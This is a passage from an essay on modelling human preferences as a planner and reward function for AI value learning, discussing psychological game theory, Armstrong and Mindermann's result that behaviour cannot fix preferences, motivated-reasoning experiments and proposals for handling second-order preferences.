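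These exclusions make sense for someone designing a robot, who has no reason to care what it would do in a room it never enters. But people seem to care about what they would do in situations they never face. The man might be ashamed to learn that he would have betrayed a fugitive, even if he also knew he would never meet one.

His wish may still be an ordinary preference if he thinks a fugitive could come. Suppose hiding one is worth 50 more to him than betraying one. If the chance that one comes is 0.01, being someone who would hide a fugitive is worth 0.5. If the chance is 0.0001, it is worth 0.005, and if there is no chance, it is worth nothing. We can test this by asking whether he would care less about his character if he moved somewhere with no secret police, where no fugitive would come. If he would care just as much, R cannot express what he wants.

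R cannot express the man's wish to be someone who would do the right thing, even if a modeller includes his courage in the state as a fact about him that holds whether or not anyone knocks. R could then give a higher value to states in which he is brave, but his policy must also include an action for the state in which he is brave and a fugitive knocks. A policy of betraying the fugitive in that state earns exactly as much as a policy of hiding them, so calling him "brave" doesn't constrain what he would do. For the word to mean anything in the model, the modeller must connect it to something the man doesn't choose, such as how quickly his heart races when he is in danger. R can then express a wish to be less fearful.

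### Rewards that depend on the person's own plan

R could express the second wish if it took the man's whole policy as an input. But his policy is p(R), so R would depend on the policy and the policy would depend on R. Let R_π be the reward function that applies to someone whose policy is π. A policy fits the model only if the planner returns it when given its own reward function:

p(R_π) = π

There may be several policies like this, or none. For the man in the peaceful country, hiding fugitives and betraying them both qualify. R_π includes a bonus if he would hide fugitives under π, but the bonus is fixed once π is fixed, so the planner cannot increase the reward by changing what he would do.

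The same circularity appears in preferences about plans that people do carry out. Suppose a smoker is ashamed of breaking a resolution, and the shame is worse the more confident they were of keeping it. If a is the probability they gave beforehand to abstaining tonight, smoking is worth 3 − 5a and abstaining is worth 0. If they were sure they would abstain, smoking is worth −2 and they abstain, while if they were sure they would smoke, it is worth 3 and they smoke, so either expectation turns out to be correct. A third solution is a = 0.6, where both options are worth 0 and the smoker remains unsure what they will do.

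Economists study such circles in psychological game theory, which Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced in *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (1989). In ordinary game theory, each player's utility depends only on the outcome. Psychological game theory lets it also depend on what the players believe, including what they expect each other to do. A psychological equilibrium is a set of plans and beliefs in which everyone's beliefs are correct and everyone's plan is best given those beliefs. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (2016) notes that we can check whether a set of plans is an equilibrium by considering only the case in which everyone expects those plans and knows that the others do too.

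Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, adapt an example from the 1989 paper in which Bob can act boldly or timidly and cares what Ann expects of him. If Ann gives probability α to his acting boldly, he gets 2 − α from acting boldly and 3(1 − α) from acting timidly, so boldness is better only when α is above 0.5. If Ann is sure which way he will act, he acts that way, which gives two equilibria. In the third, he acts boldly with probability 0.5 and Ann expects this.

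Only Bob makes a choice, and in an ordinary game he would take the action with the highest utility. Here, though, the equilibria are worth different amounts to him. He gets 3 if Ann correctly expects him to be timid and 1 if she correctly expects him to be bold. If she expects him to be bold, he can't reach the better equilibrium by acting timidly, because he would get 0.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove that an equilibrium exists whenever utilities vary continuously with beliefs. Their proof does not cover utilities that depend on a player's own plan, like the smoker's. Their later survey, *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (2020), shows with an example about disappointment that such a player may have two rational plans or none.

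A gambler can keep a sure sum x or bet, which gives 2 or 0 with equal probability. The gambler subtracts a penalty from the money received whenever it falls short of what they expected under their plan:

utility = money − θ × (expected money − money − k), if the part in brackets is positive

Here θ measures how much disappointment hurts, and a shortfall of up to k causes no disappointment. This table gives the value of each action after each plan, and the last column gives the better action.

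| Gambler | Plan | Keep | Bet | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.7, θ = 1, k = 0 | keep | 0.7 | 0.65 | keep |
| | bet | 0.4 | 0.5 | bet |
| x = 0.5, θ = 4, k = 0.5 | keep | 0.5 | 1 | bet |
| | bet | 0.5 | 0 | keep |

The first gambler should carry out whichever plan they make, though planning to keep the money is worth 0.2 more than planning to bet. If they planned to bet, they would be disappointed to receive only 0.7, so betting is better for them. The second gambler should abandon whichever plan they make. If they plan to keep the money, losing a bet would not disappoint them, so they should bet. If they plan to bet, losing would disappoint them so much that they should keep the money.

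In their 2009 paper, Battigalli and Dufwenberg suggest that players in such cases must be able to have uncertain beliefs about their own plans. If the second gambler believes they will bet with probability 0.5, they expect to receive 0.75. Betting is then worth 1 − 0.5 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5, the same as keeping the money, so this expectation can be correct.

An enlarged state can represent part of this. If the state includes a, the smoker's expectation of abstaining, R can give 3 − 5a to smoking tonight, and a rational planner will smoke when a is below 0.6 and abstain when it is above. The transition function T must then specify how a is set. If the smoker predicts tonight from how often past resolutions lasted, T can include this rule without circularity. If the expectation must match what the smoker will do, T would have to depend on the policy, but the model fixes T before the planner chooses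 a policy. The modeller must therefore add a requirement that expectations are correct, and a rule for choosing between solutions when there are several.

An earlier action can sometimes indicate which solution a person is in. In another of Battigalli and Dufwenberg's games, Ann can take a safe payoff of 1 or trust Bob. If she trusts him, he can share, which gives each of them 2, or grab everything, which leaves her with nothing. Bob feels guilty if he disappoints her. The game has equilibria with and without trust, but if Ann trusts Bob, he can infer that she thought he was at least 50% likely to share. Grabbing is worth 4 − 5α to him, where α is the probability she gave to sharing, so it is now worth at most 1.5. Sharing is worth 2, so he should share. Similarly, a smoker who throws away a full packet of cigarettes probably expects to abstain.

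### "Do you want to learn the truth?"

Armstrong considers it equivalent to ask the believer whether she wants to doubt her deity and whether she wants to learn the truth, but he thinks she would answer the two questions very differently. If she says no to the first and yes to the second, she may seem to both want and not want the same outcome, and no reward function can give one outcome two values.

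But the questions are equivalent only for someone who knows that her deity doesn't exist. She thinks it does, so she expects learning the truth to confirm her faith. Suppose R again gives her 10 for continuing to believe and 2 for learning the truth, and she is 95 percent sure of her faith. Learning the truth is then worth 2 + 0.95 × 10 = 11.5, which is more than the 10 she gets by leaving the question alone. If she merely came to doubt the deity, she would lose the 10 and, as she sees it, learn nothing. A single R is therefore consistent with both of her answers. If she were less than 80 percent sure, she would not want to learn the truth either.

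Jeffrey's theory gives the same result, because "I learn the truth" and "I come to doubt" are true in different possibilities. The two propositions would coincide only if the believer were certain that her deity did not exist, and then she would no longer be a believer.

This makes it hard to test whether her answers are a framing error, meaning that she responds to the wording of a question when she should respond only to its content. The usual test is to show people that two questions are equivalent and see whether they change their answers. She could not accept that these two are equivalent without losing the faith that the questions are about. A better test would use questions that she can already recognise as equivalent, such as these:

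- If your deity did not exist, would you want to find out?
- If your deity did not exist, would you want to go on believing in it?

If she answers yes and then no, she wants the truth even if it means losing her faith. If she answers no and then yes, she wants to keep her faith even if it is false, and wanted to learn the truth only because she expected to like it. Answering yes to both would be inconsistent, since finding out that her deity does not exist would mean no longer believing in it. If she withdrew one of those answers when someone pointed out the inconsistency, her mistake would belong in the planner, p.

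She might instead stand by both answers. Perhaps she sees seeking the truth as honest and giving up her faith as disloyal, and wants to think of herself as neither dishonest nor disloyal. Her preference would then depend on how her options are described. Jeffrey's theory does not allow this, because two sentences that are true in exactly the same possibilities must have the same desirability. *Language-based Games* (2013) extends psychological game theory so that utility can depend on how a situation is described in a chosen language.

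In the planner-reward model, the modeller could include in the state the words a person uses to think about what she is doing. This is reasonable if those thoughts matter to her, since a thought is an event in her mind like any other. But a modeller who always does this can explain any pair of conflicting answers as a preference about descriptions, and so will never find a framing error.

The wording of a goal can also affect behaviour without affecting what a person wants. In Abel and Ho's example, wanting to eat out less is nearly the same goal as wanting to cook at home more. The second version may be more useful, because planning one dish is easier than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. Someone who cooked more often after adopting it would have the same R and a better plan.

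The believer Armstrong describes has different beliefs from his, and this difference is enough to explain both of her answers. Her answers would be evidence against the model only if she also gave conflicting answers to questions she considered equivalent.

### Personal identity and values tied to a context

Armstrong also doubts that personal identity fits the model easily. People want to remain alive, happy and curious themselves, not just for someone to be. A state that describes the world from outside lists people and their experiences but does not mark any of them as "me". The modeller can add a marker, and in ordinary life it is obvious who should get it.

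It is less obvious for the young Russian, who regards his conservative later self almost as another person. If identity comes in degrees, as Parfit thought, R could give less weight to the happiness of selves who have less in common with his present self. R can express this view or competing ones, but a person who has never thought about the question may have no preference for the modeller to express.

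Values that depend on context raise a similar problem. Armstrong considers five values that psychologists have proposed as foundations of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. He thinks care still makes sense but purity no longer does, because people's disgust at certain foods and strangers has little to do with actual danger. He thinks the other three make only partial sense in modern societies, where laws against nepotism forbid much of what loyalty once required. He expects AI to change society so much that more values will lose their context.

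R must give a number to every state, including states in societies that nobody has imagined. This requires completeness, the first condition that Bowling and colleagues list, and they acknowledge that being indifferent between two things is different from having no preference between them. A villager who values loyalty to the clan may have no view about a world without clans. If the modeller gives that world a value of 0, R will rank it equal to every other state worth 0, even though the villager never made that judgment.

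Armstrong suggests that such values may be a reason to preserve or recreate the contexts in which they make sense. If a villager agreed, R could express that preference by giving higher reward to states in which clans still exist and people still feel loyal to them.

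## Telling a preference about beliefs from a bias in reasoning

A modeller can write a reward function that makes it rational for the believer to leave a sceptical book unread, but this does not show that she has the preferences it describes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function, even a very different one, predicts the same behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

### Every reward function fits every policy

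Their theorem has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

For the first part, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π, and p counts as a planner because the definition requires only a function from reward functions to policies. The second part holds because saying that p can produce π means that p returns π for at least one reward function.

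A small example shows how little an observer can learn about R from behaviour. Suppose the believer can face only two situations: she is offered a sceptical book, or she is offered the same book with a guarantee that reading it won't make her lose her faith. She can read or decline in each, so she has four possible policies. Suppose there are only three candidates for R. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each candidate, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners and 3 × 64 = 192 planner-reward pairs. An observer who sees what she does in both situations can rule out three quarters of the pairs. But 16 pairs remain for each candidate, so if all the pairs were equally likely at the start, the observer has learned nothing about R.

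Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning found milder ambiguities. For example, several reward functions may explain what a perfectly rational person does in one town, but watching the person in enough different towns will narrow them down. Watching the person in more towns doesn't necessarily help when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is.

This matters to anyone who wants to help the believer. Suppose a librarian can give her the book or hide it. If she cares more about truth than faith, giving it is worth 1 to her and hiding it is worth −1. If she cares more about faith, the values are reversed. Either choice might therefore be 2 units worse than the alternative. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no method guarantees a smaller one. Tom Everitt and several coauthors proved a general version of this result in 2017, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply.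 For any policy a helper follows, some reward function makes the policy's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### A guarantee against losing faith

Here are three explanations of why the believer declines a book with a 0.3 chance of ending her faith. In the first row, R assigns 10 to continued belief and 2 to learning the truth, as before.

| What she values (R) | How she plans (p) | Book alone | Book with a guarantee |
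|---|---|---|---|
| her faith, and the truth a little | rationally | declines | reads |
| only the truth | discards any option involving threatening evidence | declines | declines |
| doing whatever she in fact does | takes the action with the highest immediate reward | declines | either |

A rational person who values her faith can read threatening evidence and learn the truth at no risk if someone she trusts guarantees that she will still believe afterwards. A person who values truth but avoids threatening evidence will still decline, because the guarantee doesn't make the evidence less threatening. The guarantee therefore distinguishes between these two explanations. It can't test the explanation that she values whatever she does, because a modeller can fit that reward function to her choice after seeing it.

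Armstrong's believer thinks her deity already provides such a guarantee, so her refusal counts against the explanation that she is rationally protecting her faith.

But the test rules out only a particular combination of planner and reward function. Suppose she reads the book once she has the guarantee. A modeller who thinks she values only the truth can switch to a planner that discards an option only when it puts her faith at risk. With this planner, she would decline the book without the guarantee and read it with the guarantee, just as a rational person who values her faith would. Varying the book's chance of ending her faith might distinguish the two explanations, but the modeller could then revise the planner again.

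The theorem already accounts for all such tests, because it assumes that the observer knows the believer's whole policy, including what she would do with every possible book and guarantee. Real observers know much less, so tests still help them rule out explanations they had taken seriously.

The revised planner also seems contrived, because a love of truth combined with errors that produce exactly the same behavior as a love of faith is a more complicated explanation than a love of faith alone. This suggests choosing the simplest planner-reward pair that fits the behavior.

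### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They then construct three pairs for any policy π, which they call degenerate:

| Pair | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | 0 for everything | returns π whatever the reward function |
| (p_g, R_π) | 1 for the action π takes in each state, 0 for any other | takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
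| (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 for the action π takes in each state, 0 for any other | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

These planner-reward pairs all produce the same policy, π. They could describe the believer as someone who wants nothing and follows a routine, as someone who wants only to do what she does, or as someone who always chooses what she hates most.

The degenerate pairs are simple because a program that contains the policy needs only a little more code to produce them. No other pair that fits the policy can be much simpler, because a program can produce the policy from any such pair by applying p to R. For illustration, suppose the shortest program for the believer's policy has 1,000,000 bits, applying a planner to a reward function takes 20 bits, and building a degenerate pair from a policy takes 50. Every pair that fits then needs at least 999,980 bits, since a shorter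 one would give a shorter program for the policy. A degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,050 bits, so it is at most 70 bits longer than the simplest pair.

Another construction reverses what a person wants. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats R as p would treat −R. Then:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

So if (p, R) fits, (−p, −R) fits too and takes only a few more symbols to write. If the believer rationally tries to keep her faith, the reversed pair describes someone who wants to lose it and plans as badly as possible. A machine that used the reversed pair to help her would try to destroy her faith.

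A difference of a few symbols could matter. If each extra bit makes an explanation half as likely, a pair that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely. But it isn't obvious which of the two pairs is longer. An instruction to choose the lowest total is about as short as one to choose the highest, and storing penalties may be as easy as storing rewards.

The results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language in which basic steps, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign, take little code.

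"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" also considers other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time does not exclude the pair with no rewards, because its planner takes about as long to run as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner p or only the reward function R doesn't help either, because one part of each degenerate pair is trivial. Requiring p and R to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a modeller could then use one of them in some states and another in the rest, dividing the complexity between p and R in any proportion.

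### Whether reasonable pairs are complex

These results show that degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but the correct pair might be equally simple or slightly simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is more complex, but they present this as a conjecture because nobody has a formal definition of a "reasonable" pair, by which they mean one that agrees with human judgements about what is rational.

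They argue that a reasonable pair must specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to include how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. For example, when the planner is indifferent or greedy, the person never falls short of the best possible reward.

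They also argue that the policy does not settle which of its features are mistakes. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about risk was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing a planner-reward pair therefore adds information that the policy lacks. Philosophers and economists have long sought a simple method of extracting preferences from behaviour, without success.

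None of these arguments is conclusive. A reasonable pair can be very complex without being more complex than the policy, which is the product of a complicated brain. If people act by applying a planner to a reward function, the shortest program for the believer's policy might contain that planner and reward function. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to include the reasonable pair to produce the policy.

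The argument may also prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and someone could always propose initial conditions that list every event and laws that do nothing. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. One difference is that physicists need laws to predict things they have not yet observed, whereas an observer who knows the believer's whole policy can already predict everything she does. But a physicist who knew every event would still need to choose between sets of laws to say what would have happened in other circumstances.

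These criticisms don't rule out the sign-reversed pair, because it is about as simple as the reasonable pair, no matter how simple the reasonable pair is. So an observer who relies on simplicity alone still can't tell whether the believer wants to keep her faith or lose it.

### Motivated reasoning and honest updating

Social scientists have a similar problem when they study motivated reasoning, in which people's wishes influence what they conclude from evidence. The political scientist Andrew Little shows in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* that, in a standard kind of model, anyone who reasons this way has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person whose wishes don't influence their conclusions but who reaches the same beliefs after any evidence.

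A simple version of such a model multiplies three numbers:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence × effect of the motive

Suppose a reader starts with even odds that her deity exists, and her wish to believe doubles the odds whatever she reads. She reads a book whose evidence is four times as likely if the deity does not exist. Her odds become 1 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, a probability of about 0.33. An unbiased reader who started with odds of 2 to 1 would also end at 1/2. If both had read equally strong evidence for the deity instead, both would have ended at 8 to 1. Asking what they believed beforehand doesn't help tell the readers apart if the first reader's wish had already affected her answer.

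Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this problem by giving people messages from which an honest reasoner could learn nothing. Participants answered questions such as what the American murder rate was at the end of Obama's presidency, giving a guess they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong, and participants had to estimate the chance that it came from True News.

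The participant has reported a 0.5 chance that the answer is higher than their guess. On that estimate, True News and Fake News are equally likely to send the message "higher", so the message doesn't indicate which of them sent it. This is true even if a wish influenced the guess. For the participant to think one source more likely because of the message, the wish would also have to influence how they judged the message.

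Thaler recruited Americans online in 2018, and 987 passed the attention and comprehension checks. Across nine political topics, participants who favoured one party thought messages that suited it were 9 percentage points (standard error 0.6) more likely to come from True News than messages that did not. The gap was statistically significant for eight of the nine topics. Trust in messages about neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell between the two. A replication a year later gave similar results.

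This is strong evidence that party loyalty affected the answers, but weaker evidence about what people believed. Participants earned points for accurate estimates, but a small exaggeration lowered their expected score only slightly. Someone who thought the chance was 0.5 could expect 75 points for saying so and 74 for saying 0.6. A loyal Republican might have given up the point to side with the party.

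Even sincere answers would not show that people wanted to hold the beliefs they favoured. Thaler stresses that people in the model do not distort their beliefs for any purpose. A participant might be ashamed to learn of the bias and want to be rid of it. The bias would then belong in the planner, p, and the only preference in R about belief would be a wish to reason better.

Thaler's messages are unlike most political information. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used real arguments about ballot propositions and varied their order. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule reaches the same belief whatever order the evidence comes in. But if people interpret arguments to suit their party, learning which party supports a proposition should affect them more before they hear the arguments than after.

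Little and Nunnari found no such difference. Endorsements from people's own party influenced them more than twice as much as an argument in favour did, but this could be rational for people who think their party usually supports good policies. Order did matter in another experiment, which assigned people a side to argue. Among people who learned their side after seeing the information, an intention to vote for the proposition was about 7 percent more common in those who had to defend it than in those who had to oppose it. The difference was nearly 12 percent among people who knew their side from the start. Order can also affect memory for reasons unrelated to motives, but this explanation is less likely because order had no effect in the first experiment.

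### When the bias depends on what a person wants

In these experiments, researchers had to use participants' party or assigned side to guess what they wanted to believe. Qiao (2026) instead gave 193 students a reason to prefer one outcome in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*. A computer chose one of two carts by tossing a coin, then drew a ball from one of the cart's two urns, X and Y. Students saw the ball's colour and estimated the probability that it came from an urn marked X. In one block of tasks, they received 5 tokens whichever urn the ball came from. In another, they received 25 tokens if it came from X and 5 if it came from Y, a difference of about 13 cents. In both blocks, they could also win a prize for accurate estimates.

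The carts support different conclusions from the same ball. In one task, X and Y were equally likely, and the proportions of purple balls were:

| | Urn X | Urn Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 70% | 25% |
| Cart B | 35% | 85% |

When the ball is purple, the probability of X is 0.74 if it came from cart A and 0.29 if it came from cart B. A Bayesian averages these, giving more weight to the cart that makes purple more likely, and gets 0.49. Some people instead use only the cart that best fits the colour, which here is B, and answer 0.29.

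Qiao's model multiplies the odds of X by a number t for how much the person prefers X. This also affects how well each cart seems to fit:

| Strength of the wish (t) | Answer from averaging | Answer from the best-fitting cart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no wish) | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 1.7 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 1.8 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

Averaging makes the answer rise smoothly, but if someone uses only one cart, the answer jumps when t passes about 1.71 and they switch from B to A. Similarly, a slightly stronger wish to believe could lead a religious person to adopt a quite different explanation of why prayers go unanswered.

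The extra payment raised the students' estimates for X by 1.7 percentage points on average. The effect was 8.4 points among the 17 percent or so (about 33 students) whose answers in the equal-payment block suggested they used the best-fitting cart, and 0.5 points among the more than 60 percent who seemed to average. The size of the effect in the first group is uncertain because the group was so small. Qiao also expected the effect on users of the best-fitting cart to be larger when the two carts fitted almost equally well. The estimates were in that direction but were not statistically significant.

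The money depended on the urn, not on what students believed about it, so a reward function that covers only money gives them no reason to favour X. If they wanted only money, their error belongs in the planner, p. The error changed when the payments changed, so p must make different mistakes for different reward functions R, which the model allows.

This suggests another explanation of the believer's behaviour. She may want to keep her faith, and her planner may use that wish when it interprets evidence. She would then have both the preference and the bias, so a modeller wouldn't have to choose between them. She could even read the sceptical book without much risk to her faith, because her wish would weaken the book's effect on her.

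Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, describe belief change in this way. In their model, a person weighs the usefulness of a new belief against the cost of moving away from the old one. They measure this cost by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. In a simple version, the person chooses new probabilities q(s) to maximise:

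sum over states s of q(s) × [log P(evidence, given s) + u(s)] − divergence of q from the old probabilities

Here u(s) is the value of believing that s is the case. The solution makes q(s) proportional to:

old probability of s × P(evidence, given s) × e^u(s)

If u is 0 for every state, this is Bayes' rule. Otherwise the last factor has the same effect as the motive in the formula for odds. Suppose the believer starts with a probability of 0.9 that her deity exists, and the book's evidence is nine times as likely if the deity does not exist. Bayes' rule would lower her probability to 0.5. If u is 1.1 when the deity exists and 0 otherwise, her odds are about three times what Bayes' rule gives, and she ends at 0.75.

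Hyland and Albarracin argue that such resistance to evidence is not necessarily a flaw, because changing one's mind takes effort and can mean losing friends or status. Their simulations reproduced familiar patterns such as confirmation bias, in which people favour evidence for what they already think. But Little's result applies to the simple version too, because an honest person with a higher starting probability would reach the same beliefs. The value u also combines comfort with acceptance by a group, so a high u does not show that someone wants a belief for its own sake.

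### Assumptions that narrow the choice

An observer choosing between planner-reward pairs needs a normative assumption, which is one about what counts as a person's reward or bias that behaviour alone cannot establish. The observer can make one by allowing only certain biases. Evans and colleagues allowed false beliefs, hyperbolic discounting and random noise, which excluded a planner that returns the same policy for every R. Their answer still depended on how common they assumed each error to be. The probability they gave that the walker preferred the café was 0.59, and it increased when they assumed that very noisy choices were less likely.

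The list of allowed biases can also settle the question in advance. If it doesn't include a tendency to avoid threatening evidence, a modeller has to explain the believer's behaviour in another way, such as by a reward for keeping her faith. If it includes that tendency but R can't depend on beliefs, the modeller may conclude that she is biased.

Another approach assumes that one part of the mind has the person's real goals. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, models a dieter with a fast, automatic system 1 and a slower, deliberate system 2. System 1 assigns a reward of 1 to a donut and 0 to a kale smoothie, while system 2 assigns them −1 and 1. Overriding system 1 takes ψ units of effort for each unit of system 1 reward given up. The donut is worth −1 overall and the smoothie 1 − ψ, so the dieter eats the donut if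 ψ is above 2.

A standard method would infer that a dieter with a ψ of 3 prefers donuts, and an assistant that relied on this inference might offer more of them. But the same dieter may order the smoothie for tomorrow if system 1 discounts future rewards much more steeply than system 2 does. Suppose system 1 multiplies tomorrow's rewards by 0.45 and system 2 by 0.9. The smoothie is then worth 0.9 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.45, which is better than the donut's −0.9. Peysakhovich adapted the standard method to recover both systems' rewards from such choices.

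Helping the dieter also requires assuming that system 2's rewards are the ones that count, as Peysakhovich acknowledges. This assumption is plausible for the dieter but less obvious for the believer. On reflection, she might want to learn the truth and need to overcome her fear of the book, or she might want to keep her faith and need to resist her curiosity about the book.

An observer could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, also called Alice, who has three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she has the better hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence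 that he has the better hand. Her reward functions in these two cases are opposites, but she calls in both.

Her decision procedure would distinguish them. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 0.5, she wants money. If she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below 0.5, she wants him to win. The theorem does not rule this method out, because two procedures can produce the same policy. But the observer must know which part of the procedure represents the chance of winning. A programmer may have labelled that part in a program, but the parts of a brain have no labels. For example, a scan might show that the believer's brain calculates something before she puts the book down, but someone would still have to establish whether it was the chance of losing her faith or how unpleasant the book would be.

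People can also say what they want. The believer seems to be describing a bias if she says, "I know I ought to read it, but I can't face it," and a preference if she says, "I don't want to risk losing my faith." But speaking is an action, so her policy already includes whatever she says, and a degenerate pair can account for it as easily as for the rest of her behavior. Her statements are evidence about R only if the observer assumes that what people say about their goals is usually true.

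Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people regularly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. Their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people must share some normative assumptions. Trusting what others say about themselves is probably one of these assumptions, but the order of questions can change what people say they value, and people often fail to notice their own biases.

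The believer's statements about her faith may be especially unreliable, because someone who wants to keep a belief may also want to think she holds it for good reasons. If she says she does not fear the evidence and simply has better things to read, her wish to believe may have influenced that answer. An admission that she is afraid of the book would be more convincing, since she would probably prefer not to be afraid of it.

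## Models that treat second-order preferences as a separate part

If the believer admits that she is afraid of the sceptical book and wishes she were not, a modeller could believe her and treat the fear as a bias. Several proposals for AI systems build on this idea. They keep a person's wishes about their own mind separate from the reward function, R, and use them to correct R or to limit what an assistant may do in pursuing it.

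### Counting as bias only what a person disowns

Armstrong's *Learning (meta-)preferences* lists human attitudes that "true preferences plus noise" describes badly, including the wish not to lose a religious belief. The proposal starts with the person's revealed preferences, a reward function fitted to what they did, and corrects this function with a bias term determined only by their higher-order preferences. A factor that influences their decisions counts as a bias if they disown it at some level, and otherwise it stays in the reward.

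People can disown a particular influence on their decisions, such as prejudice or worry. They can also want their decisions to have a property they lack, such as consistency from one day to the next. In a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a waitress offers him apple or blueberry pie, and he orders apple. When she returns to say there is also cherry, he says that in that case he will have the blueberry. Most people would not want to choose like this, so they have a second-order preference that options they don't take should not affect their choice.

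But a dinner guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy breaks the same rule, because the guest would switch to a smaller slice if someone else took the largest first. The guest's behavior is reasonable, and Armstrong suggests that a third-order preference can exempt it from the rule. The proposal allows three levels of preference above the first, the limit Stanovich thought realistic.

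As a simplification, Armstrong adopts the rule that higher-level preferences override lower-level ones when they conflict, because it isn't clear how to weigh one level against another. For example, someone may want to procrastinate less, but not at the cost of their imagination. Under this rule, they would need a third-order preference for preserving their imagination in order to limit the second-order preference to procrastinate less.

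Suppose an assistant applies this method to the believer, using only her behaviour over the past year so that the assistant can't influence the data. She has avoided sceptical books. If she never disowns the avoidance, it remains part of her reward, and the assistant keeps such books out of her way. If she disowns the fear behind it, the assistant offers her a sceptical book. If she also thinks her wish to be braver is vanity and wants to be rid of it, the assistant takes the book away. The assistant follows her highest-order preference, however weak it is, so the method assumes that such preferences have the authority Frankfurt had trouble justifying.

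The method also has difficulty with biases that people don't know they have. Armstrong's list includes people who are prejudiced without realising it. An assistant could ask them what they would disown on reflection, but the choice of questions can influence the answers. For example, asking the believer whether she wants to doubt her deity might lead to a different bias term than asking whether she wants to learn the truth.

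### Weak wishes and strong desires

Armstrong later co-wrote *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), which rejects strict precedence. It warns that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference.

Suppose the believer's fear of the book has a weight of 6 and her curiosity about it a weight of 4, so she leaves it unread. Under strict precedence, any wish not to be ruled by fear, however weak, removes all 6, and the assistant should give her the book. A more moderate rule would remove only a share s of the fear, with s depending on how strongly she disowns it. The assistant should then give her the book only if 6 × (1 − s) < 4, or s > 1/3. Franklin and colleagues call for such a balance but do not say how to calculate it.

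They also question the popular way of avoiding the problem by serving the preferences a person would have with full information, enough time and no pressure. Favouring these conditions is itself a meta-preference, and not everyone shares it. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. The believer might think that she sees most clearly when she prays and that a year of detached study would cloud her judgement. An assistant that asked what she would want after such a year would already be favouring study over prayer.

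The paper separates meta-preferences from what it calls preference-change preferences, which concern how a preference forms. A smoker may want to lose the craving for cigarettes but object to losing it through hidden messages in a film, even though the result is what they wanted. Franklin and colleagues cite the view that subliminal influence violates autonomy because people can't understand where the resulting preference came from. On this view, induced addiction is unacceptable, while learning and deliberately working on one's own character are fine.

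The woman who valued her faith less if it came from hypnosis had a preference of this kind. An assistant that respected this preference could suggest prayers or a reading group if she asked for help keeping her faith, but it could not quietly reorder her search results to help her keep it. It is less clear how common such preferences are. The paper's examples come mostly from ethical guidance and a draft of the European Union's AI Act, which show what scholars and regulators think people should be protected from, but not how much people themselves mind such influence.

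### Building a utility function out of thoughts

Armstrong's most detailed proposal is "Research Agenda v0.9". The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the right assumptions and leave most of the work of inferring preferences to the AI.

The main assumption is that preferences are found in a person's thoughts. A "partial preference" is a comparison someone makes in their head between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. Treating these comparisons as the person's preferences is a normative assumption. This assumption avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which concerns only behaviour.

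Most people have never made most of the comparisons a system would need, so the agenda includes the answers they would give to short hypothetical questions. It excludes long scenarios that might sway their answers. The system groups similar comparisons, extends them to new situations, weights each by how strongly the person feels about it, and adds them together. Second-order preferences raise or lower these weights. As in the paper with Franklin, a weak second-order preference need not override a strong first-order one.

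The agenda also tries to remove the effects of false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the system counts happiness and respect as his preferences. If the relationship would bring him neither, the system would steer him away from it.

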